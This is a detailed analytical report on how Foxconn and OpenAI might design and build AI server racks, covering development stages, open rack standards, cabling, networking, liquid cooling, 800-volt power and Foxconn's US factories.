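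| Prototype | Build a few racks and get them to work, sometimes with older chips | Tray layout, network cards and the ratio of CPUs to GPUs |
| Validation | Run racks for long periods at the limits of heat and power | Weak parts, coolant flow and power settings |
| Pilot run | Make a small batch on the real production line | Assembly steps, factory tests and some minor parts |
| Volume production | Make racks at the full rate | Software and settings, with hardware changes left to the next version |

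The Vera Rubin compute tray shows why the early stages matter so much. Nvidia replaced most of the cables and all the hoses inside it with a circuit board and fixed connections. According to Nvidia, assembling a tray now takes five minutes rather than nearly two hours. This cuts the assembly time for a rack's 18 trays from about 36 hours to an hour and a half. At Foxconn's rate of roughly 1,000 racks a week, that would save more than 34,000 hours of assembly every week. Testing during a pilot run could not produce this saving, because it depends on the layout of the whole tray. Such savings are worth more where wages are high, which makes them relevant to the plan to build racks in the United States.

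OpenAI and Foxconn have not said at which stage OpenAI gets its "early access". With a prototype, OpenAI can run its models on the rack and ask for a different balance of parts, but by the pilot run it can mainly decide whether to buy. A customer's tests can come even later. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* reports that journalists visiting one of Nvidia's laboratories in July 2026 saw Vera Rubin racks running work for OpenAI, apparently including its GPT-Rosalind model. Nvidia was already making the rack in volume by then, so OpenAI could still learn how to run its models well on the hardware, but it was far too late to change the layout of the chips.

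Even a small change can require more testing. Nvidia has a set of tests for suppliers of coolant distribution units, the pumps and heat exchangers that circulate liquid through the racks. Its catalogue shows which units are ready as samples and which are ready for mass production. A new American supplier would have to go through a similar process, so Foxconn can't simply swap in a local part at the last stage.

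### What "more chipsets" asks of a rack

A rack can accept several makes of chip only if their trays all fit it. A tray connects to the rack only through the rails that hold it, the busbar that powers it, the couplings that bring coolant and the connectors that carry data. If the rails, busbar and couplings follow a common standard, a manufacturer can use one frame design for trays with different chips. It can also order the same busbars and pipes for all of them, which makes a new supplier easier to justify.

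Much of this standard-setting happens in the Open Compute Project (OCP), an organisation founded by Meta in which companies share hardware designs. Nvidia gave OCP its GB200 rack and tray designs in 2024 and the Vera Rubin designs in October 2026. The latest version of Nvidia's rack standard, MGX 1.2, includes coolant couplings that connect automatically when a tray slides in, and a liquid-cooled busbar for 5,000 amperes. Nvidia also published a shared specification with AMD, Google and Meta for the power, cooling and layout of AI data centres, though it is still at version 0.7. Liang (2026) described OCP's work as shifting from open servers to whole AI data centres in *OCP 2026 shifts AI competition from chips to rack-scale systems*.

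Nvidia's competitors publish designs too. *AMD unveils Helios rack-scale AI platform to target hyperscale buildouts* (Chen, 2026) reported that AMD was offering its Helios rack as an open alternative to competing designs. *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP* (Martin, 2026) describes Helion, an "open blueprint" AMD added in October 2026 that lets manufacturers adjust the computing in a rack for customers who run AI agents.

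The data connectors are much harder to standardise than the metalwork. Nvidia's GPUs use its own links, NVLink, so a tray of AMD chips could fit the rails and still not work with them. Nvidia has begun to open this part through NVLink Fusion, which is meant to let other companies' accelerators join the same kind of rack. Another version of its rack has a spine based on Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks, and can take up to 256 GPUs or other accelerators. Software is a further obstacle, because engineers have to adapt and tune a model's code for each make of chip.

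For these reasons, Foxconn is more likely to build a family of racks that share many parts than one rack that mixes chips from several companies. The drawback is that the shared parts have to suit the most demanding rack. Some of Intel's new CPU racks draw about 133 kilowatts, so in a frame with power and cooling for 250 kilowatts, almost half of the capacity would go unused. Power standards are also changing. Nvidia and others are preparing to supply racks with 800-volt direct current, so a busbar that suits every chip in 2026 may not suit those of 2029.

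### How much Nvidia leaves open

Nvidia has standardised almost everything about the Vera Rubin rack, including how to ship it, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia says the rack is switched on just 47 minutes after the truck arrives. The cables of the scale-up network come in cartridges that suppliers have already assembled and tested. Buyers can therefore get a proven machine quickly from any of Nvidia's more than 80 partners. For OpenAI and Foxconn, it also means that Nvidia has already made the decisions that affect a model most: how much memory each GPU has, how many GPUs to link and how fast the links are.

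If OpenAI wants a different Nvidia GPU or a larger group of linked GPUs, it has to persuade Nvidia, and it can do that without Foxconn. This is a strong reason to doubt that the Foxconn agreement gives OpenAI much control over its hardware. With racks of Nvidia's design, OpenAI and Foxconn could still choose the ratio of GPU racks to CPU and storage racks, the network between racks, the coolant and the power limits. Those choices affect cost and reliability, but cloud companies often make them when they plan a site.

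The objection is weaker for the manufacturing half of the agreement. Nvidia says its standards let partners "mix and match" parts of the rack. Foxconn could find American suppliers for the frame, busbar and pipes, or change how its workers assemble and test the rack, without changing the GPUs or the links between them. OpenAI contributes less to this work than Foxconn, though it could help by telling Foxconn which changes it would accept as a buyer. The two companies would have the most freedom on a rack for OpenAI's own accelerator, Jalapeño.

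### Foxconn's similar agreement with Intel

Foxconn also has an agreement with Intel, which designs its own chips. According to Foxconn's *Hon Hai Technology Group Announces Strategic Collaboration with Intel* (2026), dated 4 June, the companies will "explore" racks based on Intel's Xeon CPUs as well as designs for AI accelerators. They also plan to work on fast links between chips, liquid cooling and rack monitoring systems, and may offer design services for custom chips. Intel can alter a processor or its connections to suit the rack, which OpenAI can't do with a chip from Nvidia or AMD. But Intel lacks OpenAI's direct knowledge of how a leading model will use the machine.

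Foxconn's agreement with Intel is about as vague as the one with OpenAI, since Foxconn and Intel gave no quantities, prices or delivery dates. Foxconn gets information through the two agreements from Intel, which makes the processors that agents need, and from OpenAI, which is a large user of racks.

In October 2026 Intel showed racks with more than 46,000 CPU cores, many of them built to OCP's Open Rack v3 standard. Martin names Asus, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the companies behind them, but not Foxconn. Only four months had passed since the June agreement, which was probably too little time to take a new rack from specification to a trade show. But the racks show how quickly other manufacturers can use an open standard to offer the same kind of product. That openness would also make it hard for a rack designed by Foxconn and OpenAI to stay distinctive for long.

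## The parts Foxconn is to make: cabling, networking, cooling and power

Foxconn can sell parts for AI racks even if nobody buys the racks it designs with OpenAI, because a cable, busbar or pump can go into many companies' racks, especially as more racks follow open standards. OpenAI named the four groups of parts but no specific products, so "networking" could mean complete switches or only the boards and boxes around another company's chips.

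### Cabling

Copper cables carry data as rapid changes in voltage, and optical fibres carry it as pulses of light. Copper is cheaper and needs no extra electronics, but its signal fades quickly. At high frequencies the current flows mostly near the surface of the wire and the insulation absorbs part of the signal, so the loss grows with distance and speed.

Engineers measure this loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the signal's power to a tenth. If a cable loses 10 decibels per metre, 10% of the power is left after one metre, 1% after two, and 0.1% after three. A receiver can't rebuild a signal that is too weak, which limits ordinary copper cables to about two metres when each pair of wires carries 100 gigabits a second, and to about one metre at 200 gigabits.

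Glass fibre loses about 0.35 decibels per kilometre, so 99% of the light is left after 100 metres. But each end of the fibre needs a transceiver, a small module that uses a lot of electricity to turn electrical signals into light and back. In a GB200 rack, each GPU can send 7.2 terabits a second into the scale-up network. With fibre, that would take nine 800-gigabit transceivers at the GPU and nine more at the switch. A transceiver typically draws 15 watts, so the transceivers for all 72 GPUs would draw about 19 kilowatts, roughly a sixth of the rack's power.

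Nvidia therefore uses copper throughout the rack, as Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang (2026) explain in *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*. Fibre connects the racks over distances of a few metres to a few hundred metres, though copper cables with built-in amplifiers can cover some of the shortest links.

Cabling a rack is difficult because it takes about 5,000 cables, and all of them have to work. If each cable has a 99.99% chance of being free of faults, the chance that the whole set is faultless is only 61%. At 99.999% per cable, it rises to 95%. A bent contact, a sharp fold or uneven spacing between two wires can spoil a signal, so suppliers test whole cartridges of cables before shipping them. Optical links fail mostly because of ageing lasers and dust on the end of a fibre, but a technician can usually replace a transceiver without taking the rack apart.

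Amphenol, Molex and TE Connectivity sell high-speed copper cables and connectors. Foxconn competes with them through its subsidiary Foxconn Interconnect Technology. InnoLight and Coherent are large makers of transceivers, and Corning is a leading maker of fibre.

A new cable factory also risks its product becoming obsolete. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack replaces the copper cable spine with a midplane, a large circuit board. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the board has been so hard to build that Kyber has slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia replied only that "Our roadmap is intact", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). If SemiAnalysis is right, the copper spine will remain the main design for about a year longer.

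### Networking

A switch takes in data through one port and sends it out through another, so any accelerator can send data to any other without a direct cable between them. Connecting every pair of 72 GPUs directly would take 2,556 links, and each GPU could use only a small part of its bandwidth for any one of the others.

The switch trays inside a Vera Rubin rack contain Nvidia's NVLink switch chips. Foxconn can build the trays, but it has to get the chips from Nvidia. To connect racks to each other, data centres use Ethernet or InfiniBand, a competing standard whose equipment comes mainly from Nvidia. Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell design many of the chips for the fastest Ethernet switches.

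The network between racks can need many switches. A GB300 rack provides 800 gigabits a second for each GPU on this network, according to Parameter, and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, a switch chip from 2025, can serve 128 ports at that speed. In a simple two-layer network, each lower switch uses 64 ports for GPUs and 64 for links to the upper layer. This design can join up to 128 × 64 = 8,192 GPUs at full speed. Joining that many GPUs, which fill only 114 racks, takes 128 lower switches, 64 upper switches and 16,384 links.

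A larger site needs a third layer. With the same switches, the biggest three-layer network uses 20,480 switches to connect 524,288 GPUs, slightly fewer than the 576,000 accelerators a gigawatt could run. Operators often use fewer switches by providing less bandwidth between distant GPUs. Still, a gigawatt site can easily need more switches than racks, which makes networking a large market for a manufacturer.

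Apart from its chips, a switch consists mostly of circuit boards, connectors, power supplies, cooling parts and metal. Foxconn makes or assembles such equipment on a large scale. Steven Tseng, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited by Samaa TV, called it a major supplier of AI servers and networking equipment. Accton, Celestica and Quanta do similar work, while Arista and Cisco sell switches under their own names. The chip designer usually keeps much of the profit, so Foxconn can earn a thin margin even when it ships many switches.

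Fast signals also make the boards hard to make. Liu said in November 2025 that the boards under the GPUs need 60 layers, according to TrendForce. The factory has to align and bond all of them, and it usually has to scrap a board if a buried layer has a fault.

In the two-layer example, a failed lower switch would cut off 64 GPUs. A link that works badly can do more damage than one that fails completely. The GPUs in a training run regularly wait for the slowest one, so one poor connection can hold up thousands. Operators therefore install spare routes and save copies of the model so that they can restart training from them.

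Chip designers want to move the optics from the edge of the switch into the same package as the chip. These "co-packaged optics" shorten the copper path inside the switch and save power. Coinlive reports that SemiAnalysis expects mass production only in 2028 or 2029 because of poor yields, difficult integration and cost. The change will probably move work from companies that assemble cables and switches to those that package chips. Until it happens, manufacturers such as Foxconn can keep building switches with separate transceivers.

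### Cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. The heat first passes from the chip into a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels for the coolant. Pipes carry the warm coolant from the trays to the coolant distribution unit, where its heat passes through thin metal plates into a second loop of water. The second loop carries the heat out of the building, where fans blow air across the pipes or a tower evaporates some of the water. If the outside air is too warm, a large refrigeration machine called a chiller cools the water further.

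Two cooling loops cost more than one, but they keep dirt from the building's pipes out of the cold plates. The channels in the plates can be only a tenth of a millimetre wide, so the dirt would soon block them.

The heat that the coolant removes equals its flow multiplied by its specific heat and its rise in temperature. A kilogram of water takes up 4,186 joules for each degree that it warms. To remove 120 kilowatts with a rise of 10°C, a rack therefore needs

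120,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kilograms of water a second

or roughly 170 litres a minute, enough to fill a bathtub. At 227 kilowatts, Nvidia's highest planning figure for a Vera Rubin rack, the flow rises to about 325 litres a minute. Operators often mix in propylene glycol to limit corrosion and bacteria. The mixture holds less heat than pure water, so it needs about 5% more flow.

To remove 120 kilowatts of heat with air instead, fans would have to move about 10 cubic metres a second, some 3,500 times the volume of water needed. The air would pass through the front of a rack at roughly 27 kilometres an hour. Liquid cooling is now spreading from the GPUs to the network. *Hyperscalers Unveil Liquid-Cooled 800V Racks at OCP 2026* (Hart, 2026) describes IcePack, a liquid-cooled network rack from Meta.

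Heat moves only from a warmer place to a cooler one, so each step between the chip and the outside air uses up part of the available temperature difference. If coolant enters a Vera Rubin rack at 45°C and leaves at 55°C, and the heat exchanger needs a 4°C difference, the building's water must arrive at 41°C and leave at 51°C. Outside air at 35°C can cool that water without a chiller. Dirt on the exchanger's plates slows heat transfer and narrows this margin, so a system that cools well enough in its first summer may not do so in its third.

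A stopped pump is more urgent. If 20 litres of coolant stood still in a rack producing 120 kilowatts of heat, the coolant would warm by about 1.4°C every second. Operators therefore need spare pumps with backup power, and controls that slow or shut down the chips within seconds.

Leaks are the other main danger. Each liquid-cooled tray has at least two couplings, one for coolant to enter and one for it to leave. A site with 8,000 racks of 27 trays each would have at least 432,000 couplings. If one in 10,000 leaked, the operator would have about 43 leaks beside expensive electronics. A factory has to machine the seals very precisely, clean every metal particle out of the channels and test each assembly under pressure. It also has to check that the coolant won't corrode the metals, which takes time because corrosion is slow.

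Liu said that Foxconn offers complete solutions for both liquid and air cooling. Its strong competitors in this market include Vertiv, which sells coolant distribution units, and Taiwan's Delta Electronics, which promotes power and cooling together in *Delta Highlights Collaboration with NVIDIA in Advancing Energy-efficient 800 VDC Power* (2026). Another is France's Schneider Electric, which gets its liquid-cooling range from Motivair, according to Forrester's *Schneider Electric Data Center Summit 2025*.

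Schneider also supplies equipment for the last stage, outside the computer room. The data centre operator Switch (2025) announced a $1.9 billion supply agreement for Schneider's chillers and factory-built power modules on 19 November 2025, one day before OpenAI and Foxconn announced their own agreement.

### Power from grid to chip

Electricity reaches a large site at many thousands of volts, but chips run on less than one volt. In most data centres today, according to Bontigui and colleagues, a transformer lowers the voltage to 415 or 480 volts of alternating current. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which converts it to direct current and back so that batteries can take over in a power cut. At the rack, power shelves convert it to direct current again, at about 50 volts, and the busbar carries it to the trays. Small converters beside each chip then lower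 the voltage to the level the chip uses.

Each power conversion loses some energy as heat. Four conversions that are each 98% efficient deliver 92% of the original power, and removing one would raise that to 94%.

The main problem at 50 volts is the current. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 600-kilowatt rack would need

600,000 ÷ 50 = 12,000 amperes at 50 volts

600,000 ÷ 800 = 750 amperes at 800 volts

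The current falls by a factor of 16. The loss in a conductor is proportional to the square of the current, so the loss in the same conductor falls by a factor of 256 (16 × 16). With a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm, the loss would drop from 2,880 watts to about 11. Bontigui and colleagues give a factor of 278 because they start from 48 volts instead of 50.

Engineers would use much of this gain to save copper. A conductor with a sixteenth of the metal has sixteen times the resistance, so it would lose 180 watts, still far less than the original 2,880. The saving matters because Nvidia says a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, so a gigawatt of such racks would need up to 200 tonnes.

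XPU.pub's *Nvidia racks using 800 V* reports that the busbars in GB200 racks heated up when they carried more than 2,000 amperes, and that power supplies took eight of the rack's 42 slots. Nvidia calculates that a megawatt rack powered the same way would need 64 units of height for power shelves alone, which would leave no room for computing.

The 800-volt design moves the power supplies into a separate cabinet, called a power rack or sidecar. This cabinet converts ordinary alternating current to 800-volt direct current for the racks beside it. Vertiv's version has 30 modules of 30 kilowatts each and a battery that lasts at least 50 seconds, according to ServerNews' *Vertiv дополнила серию решений для электропитания 800 В DC* (2026). Supplying the full 900 kilowatts for 50 seconds would take 12.5 kilowatt-hours, much less than an electric car's battery holds.

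During training, thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating at the same moments, so their demand for power jumps up and down. Batteries help protect the power supply from these swings. Lockwood, who examined a display model of a power rack for Kyber, thinks its batteries are more for this than for keeping the GPUs running through a power cut. The model had seven 110-kilowatt shelves. Six can supply 660 kilowatts, so the seventh is probably a spare.

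At higher voltages, pulling out a direct-current connector under load can start an electric arc that keeps burning. Alternating current drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps put out an arc, but direct current does not. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*, the shared specification requires arc detection, constant monitoring of the insulation and connectors that lock while current is flowing. Factories and data centres also have to train electricians for equipment that most have never handled.

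A manufacturer can't yet build one power rack for everyone. Nvidia uses a single 800-volt supply with a return wire. Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote a specification whose standard version has one conductor at +400 volts and another at −400. Google's engineers chose 400 volts because electric car makers already buy suitable parts in large numbers. Power output also varies under this specification, with Meta's racks supplying 600 to 800 kilowatts and Google aiming for 900. These differences may narrow, because Google and Microsoft are also working with Nvidia on a common 800-volt design. Vertiv sells a rack that can supply either 800 volts or ±400 volts.

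In 2025 Nvidia listed Delta, Flex Power, Lead Wealth, LiteOn and Megmeet as its partners for 800-volt power components, and Eaton, Schneider Electric and Vertiv for larger power systems. Foxconn wasn't on the list. Liu includes power shelves and busbars among Foxconn's products, but a power shelf can hold another company's converters. Foxconn looks more like a new competitor in high-voltage conversion than an established leader.

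### How far the 800-volt change has got

By late 2026, 800-volt power was moving from pilot projects to its first commercial products, but most racks still didn't need it. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) estimates the power of three generations of Nvidia racks. Dividing those estimates by the voltage gives the current in each rack, which shows why the change could wait.

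| Rack | Power | Current at 50 volts | Current at 800 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 150 kilowatts | 3,000 amperes | 188 amperes |
| Vera Rubin | 225 kilowatts | 4,500 amperes | 281 amperes |
| Rubin Ultra | 660 kilowatts | 13,200 amperes | 825 amperes |

Vera Rubin's liquid-cooled busbar can carry up to 5,000 amperes, just enough to power the rack at 50 volts. At that voltage, Rubin Ultra in its planned Kyber rack would need more than two and a half times as much current. TrendForce therefore expected use of 800-volt power racks to rise after Rubin Ultra's launch in the second half of 2027 and to become widespread in 2028.

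Nvidia plans to move the conversion to direct current further from the chips in three steps. The dates come from StorageReview and Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*.

| Equipment | Where it converts the current | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Power rack | Beside the computing racks | Second half of 2026 |
| Power centre | Once for a row of racks | 2027 |
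| Power block | Once for a whole data hall | 2029, in the version that takes power straight from the medium-voltage supply |

A power rack needs no changes to the building's wiring, so an operator can add it to an existing site. But it leaves almost all of the old system in place, and Bontigui and colleagues estimate that it costs $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times as much as standard equipment. They also note that a Vera Rubin rack fed at 800 volts still converts the power to 50 volts for its internal busbar. Busbars and power shelves, which Foxconn already makes, will therefore stay in use for some time.

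The larger savings come when the whole building uses direct current. Nvidia promises up to 5% better efficiency between the grid and the chip. On a gigawatt site, that would free about 50 megawatts, enough for 400 more 125-kilowatt racks. Nvidia wants to sell the racks that depend on this change, so its figure is better treated as an upper limit.

*Delta's move into HVDC signals a shift in AI data-center power* (Tu, 2026) reported in August that Delta had started delivering high-voltage equipment and expected larger volumes in 2027. In November, Vertiv extended its products from single racks to groups of racks and whole data halls, according to *Vertiv Advances 800 VDC Power Architectures to Support Growing AI Data Center* (Technuter, 2026).

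It is unclear who runs the first working 800-volt data centre. Foxconn said in October 2025 that it would introduce Nvidia's 800-volt design at its data centre in Kaohsiung, Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2025), and NAND Research describes that 40-megawatt site as already operating on 800 volts. But in November 2026, the Chinese company Envision said it had completed the first commercial data centre deployment of an integrated 800-volt system, in Inner Mongolia (Tom's Hardware, *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*). These accounts could both be true if Foxconn's site is a demonstration or uses 800 volts in only part of its power chain. Either way, Foxconn has an early chance to learn from operating the equipment before it makes much of it for others.

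Forecasts for large-scale use of 800-volt power have become more cautious. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*, reported that SemiAnalysis now expected it after 2028 instead of in 2027. The delay to Kyber, the rack that is the main reason to need 800 volts, also suggests later adoption. On 25 November 2026 Schneider Electric, which sells the equipment, held a press event in Japan about how data centres should prepare for a future move to 800 volts, according to クラウド Watch's *将来の800V DC実装に向けてデータセンター業界が今しておくべきこととは* (2026).

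In May 2026 Bontigui and colleagues expected sales of power racks to peak at about $11 billion in 2028 and then fall, because new buildings will convert the current centrally. The later forecasts probably imply a later peak, but a production line for power racks could still have only a few years of strong sales. Cables, busbars and pumps also change with each generation, but manufacturers can often adapt the production lines for them more easily.

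### Foxconn's 40% and the partnership with Schneider

Liu said in November 2025 that Foxconn itself makes about 40% of the components in each rack. He did not say whether he was measuring by number of parts or by cost. A count of parts would give a screw the same weight as a GPU. A 40% share of the cost would be hard to believe, because GPUs, other processors and memory very likely account for most of a rack's price.

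Suppose, using invented figures, that a rack costs $4 million and $3 million of that is for chips and memory. If Foxconn made 40% of everything else by value, its parts would be worth $400,000, or 10% of the rack's cost. Foxconn would earn a profit on those parts as well as its assembly fee. But most of the money would go to companies such as Nvidia and the memory makers, wherever Foxconn built the rack.

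The other 60% of the components includes the processors, switch chips and memory, which Foxconn has to buy or receive from its customers. Liu's figure covers only the rack, so it excludes transformers, backup power for the building, large heat exchangers and chillers. Foxconn has less experience with this equipment.

Foxconn's partnership with Schneider Electric could fill part of this gap. On 15 June 2026, Schneider Electric (2026) announced that the two companies would develop reference designs for AI data centres, which are standard plans that customers can reuse at new sites. Foxconn contributes its racks and factories, and Schneider its power systems, cooling and energy management. Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai partners with Schneider Electric on AI data center development* (2026) reported the partnership the same day.

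The companies will also "explore" modular skids for power and cooling. A skid is a frame on which a factory mounts equipment such as pumps, pipes and electrical gear, so builders only have to connect it on site. Production was to begin later in 2026, but the companies did not say what they would produce, where or in what quantity. They named no customer and did not mention OpenAI. If the skids go ahead, Foxconn could supply some of the cooling and power equipment listed in OpenAI's announcement by building Schneider's designs.

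Nvidia is taking the same idea further with DSX POD, a plan for modular containers that arrive with computing, networking, cabling, power and liquid cooling already connected and tested. Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys is one of the partners preparing for deliveries in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026). Nvidia estimates that installation could take 14 days instead of six months. This approach would favour a manufacturer that can supply all four groups of parts together, even if specialists make better parts in each group.

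Nvidia's 14-day figure applies only to sites that already have power, cooling and network connections. TrendForce reported that in mid-2025 buyers were waiting about two and a half years on average for large transformers, and four to five years for those with the highest voltages. Some new data centres in the United States face a wait of more than five years for a grid connection. The parts that OpenAI and Foxconn listed can shorten the last stage of construction, but not the waits for transformers and grid connections.

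OpenAI has also kept its choice of suppliers open. It later invited proposals for computing, power and cooling equipment from other companies that manufacture in the United States or are ready to do so.

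## Foxconn's factories in the United States and what they can produce

Foxconn already builds AI servers in the United States. It has more than 40 facilities in 12 states, according to WFMJ's *Foxconn to use humanoid robots at Houston AI factory*. Foxconn says it is expanding research and manufacturing for American customers in Texas, Wisconsin, Ohio and California, as Newtalk新聞's *鴻海砸逾173億元增資 擴美國AI製造* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Foxconn have not named the plants that would build the racks they design together.

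### Texas

Citing TrendForce, 林 (2026) reports in *台廠伺服器進德州 投資逾70億美元* that Foxconn has six plants in Houston and is still expanding there. The plants mainly assemble servers into racks and connect racks into clusters, work that racks for OpenAI would also need.

The largest known property is Fairbanks Logistics Park in northwest Houston, which Foxconn's server subsidiary, Ingrasys, bought for $142 million in March 2025. Its four buildings have a million square feet (93,000 square metres) of floor space, according to FreightWaves' *Tech giant Foxconn creating 600 jobs with $450M Houston investment*. The Greater Houston Partnership, the local chamber of commerce, expects Foxconn to invest $450 million and create 600 jobs. Foxconn later leased two more Houston plants, totalling 601,600 square feet, for about $57 million, according to TrendForce's *Foxconn Leased Texas Plants to Expand AI Server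 Capacity* (2025).

These purchases and leases add up to six buildings and 1.6 million square feet. This matches 林's count, but the match may be coincidental because the total excludes another Houston site that Foxconn planned in late 2024 to buy for $33 million, according to TrendForce.

Foxconn has two known customers for AI servers in Houston:

- **Nvidia.** Foxconn makes Nvidia systems in a plant of 242,287 square feet, according to TechInformed. In April 2025 the state government expected production to ramp up within 12 to 15 months, as the Office of the Texas Governor wrote in *Governor Abbott Welcomes NVIDIA Investment In Texas* (2025).
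- **Apple.** In February 2025 Apple said it would work with Foxconn on a 250,000-square-foot plant for AI servers, according to Reuters' *Apple to invest $500b in US, create 20,000 jobs by 2026* (2025). Apple (2026) began shipping servers from Houston in 2025, ahead of schedule. It also plans to make its Mac mini computer in a new factory there, which will double the size of the campus.

Either plant may be one of the six buildings, so adding their floor space to the 1.6 million square feet could count it twice. It is also unclear which customer uses which building. People close to the Fairbanks purchase told Taipei Times that the site would at first serve North American customers other than Apple, but The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026) describes the same address as a plant for Apple's servers.

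The Real Deal also reports a $71.9 million expansion of about 74,000 square feet at Fairbanks, due to finish in early 2027. That is about $970 per square foot, nearly seven times the price per square foot Foxconn paid for the buildings, so most of the money will probably go into fitting out the plant, for example with power and cooling, rather than walls and a roof.

Foxconn had about 2,000 employees in the Houston region by April 2026, according to Apple World Today's *Apple manufacturing partner Foxconn has committed to investing $450 million in Houston*, which cites the Houston Chronicle.

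### California, Wisconsin and Ohio

In August 2026 Foxconn agreed to buy land and buildings in Santa Clara, California, for $55.25 million. 東森美洲電視's *鴻海突發重訊！砸17.58億買下美國廠房 AI布局再擴大* (2026) gives an area of about 110,000 square feet and notes that Foxconn cited only operational needs. AppleInsider's *iPhone maker Foxconn expands Santa Clara operation for AI hardware* (2026) reports a belief that Foxconn will turn the buildings into factories. However, the space cost $502 per square foot, three and a half times as much as Fairbanks. Nvidia has its headquarters in Santa Clara and OpenAI is within an hour's drive, so the site would make more sense for engineering and prototypes, including any early racks that OpenAI's engineers test in person, than for volume production.

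Foxconn's Wisconsin plant is in Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee. TechInformed lists Wisconsin, Texas and California as states where Foxconn is increasing AI server production, but Foxconn gives no output figure for the plant.

The Ohio plant has the closest link to OpenAI. Foxconn bought this former General Motors car factory at Lordstown in 2022 to build electric vehicles, but found too few customers. In August 2025 it sold the land, buildings and machinery to Crescent Dune for about $375 million. Press reports identified the buyer as SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in Stargate. Foxconn stayed on to run the plant, and that autumn Foxconn and SoftBank planned to make data centre equipment there for Stargate.

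The Lordstown plant has about 6.2 million square feet of floor space, almost four times what Foxconn bought and leased in Houston in 2025. It could suit bulky products such as power and cooling modules. But a car factory needs a lot of new electrical and cooling equipment before anyone can test AI racks in it, so the plant's size is a poor indicator of how many racks it could produce.

### From circuit board to working rack

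Rack production starts with bare circuit boards, which a supplier makes by bonding layers of copper and insulation. A machine prints solder paste on each board, other machines place the chips and thousands of smaller parts, and an oven melts the solder. X-ray inspection then checks the joints hidden under the chips. For Nvidia's GB300 rack, the finished board has one CPU and two GPUs, and Nvidia calls it a superchip. Each rack needs 36 superchips.

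Next, workers mount two superchips in a metal tray, press cold plates onto the chips, and add network cards and storage. They test each tray separately, because a fault is much easier to fix before the tray is in a rack.

The last stage is rack-level assembly and testing. Workers slide the trays into the frame and connect them to the busbar, the coolant pipes and the cable cartridges. They check for leaks, load the control software and run demanding programs at full power for long enough to expose weak parts. For a large order, they may also link several racks and test them as a cluster.

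Factories need a lot of electricity for these tests. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts and runs for two days, a company that finishes 1,000 racks a week would have about 286 on test at any moment, drawing 37 megawatts. At 227 kilowatts, the ceiling for a Vera Rubin rack, the load would rise to 65 megawatts. A plant with spare floor space can therefore still lack the power or cooling to finish more racks.

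Manufacturers now do some of the work in the United States at every stage except packaging and advanced memory, but the share varies greatly by stage.

| Stage | Work in the United States | Main sources elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPU chips | TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Phoenix, Arizona | Taiwan |
| Packaging, which joins GPUs and memory on one base | Amkor is building a plant in Arizona | Taiwan |
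| Advanced memory | Very little | Mainly South Korea |
| Boards with chips mounted | Wistron in Fort Worth; boards for Apple's servers in Houston | Taiwan, Mexico |
| Server trays | Foxconn in Houston, Pegatron elsewhere in Texas | Taiwan, Mexico |
| Rack assembly and test | Foxconn in Houston | Taiwan, Mexico |

American board production for Nvidia is recent. In June 2025, Evertiq (2025) cited a Nikkei report that Taiwan still made more than 90% of the GPU modules and boards for Nvidia's servers, and that Foxconn wanted to move a significant share of this work to Houston. Apple says the logic boards for its servers already come from the Houston site. The clearest evidence that Nvidia's boards are being made in the United States comes from Wistron, a Foxconn competitor, which opened a 324,000-square-foot plant in Fort Worth in July 2026. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* says the plant is scaling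 up to tens of thousands of boards a month. At 36 boards per rack, 20,000 boards a month would be enough for about 130 racks a week.

Mexico supplies much of the data centre equipment that the United States does not make. Foxconn has the largest Mexican operations of any Taiwanese server maker, according to Kelly's *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*. In 2024 it disclosed a $241 million expansion for AI servers in Chihuahua state. It also announced a factory in Guadalajara, due to open in early 2026, that was to be the world's largest for Nvidia's GB200 superchip. Mexico exported more than $70 billion of data centre equipment to the United States in 2025. Kelly sees Mexican plants making cheaper inputs for higher-value work in the United States.

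Importing boards from Asia and assembling the racks in the United States is practical because finished racks are heavy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the Fort Worth opening that a GB300 system weighs two tons, contains 1.5 million parts and costs $4 million. Boards are much easier to fly across the Pacific than whole racks, and a factory near the data centre can repair a rack that fails its final test. But a Houston plant would soon have to stop assembly without boards and memory from Asia.

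### The American share of a rack's value

There seems to be no sound public estimate of the US share of a rack's value, and it depends heavily on how one counts the chips. If a rack costs $4 million, the price Huang gave, and chips and memory account for $3 million, as in the earlier hypothetical split, everything else is worth $1 million. American assembly and parts could then contribute at most 25% of the rack's value if all the chips came from abroad.

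Labour is a tiny part of the cost of an AI rack. Even 500 hours of work on each rack, at $60 an hour for wages and benefits, would cost $30,000, or less than 1% of a $4 million price. An extra $10,000 of labour matters far less on such a rack than an extra $50 would on a phone, which helps to explain why AI racks are among the first products Foxconn wants to make in the United States. Liu told CNBC in October 2026 that American manufacturing costs are high, so the company would begin with higher-margin products such as AI server racks and data centre equipment, according to 凤凰网科技's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场* (2026).

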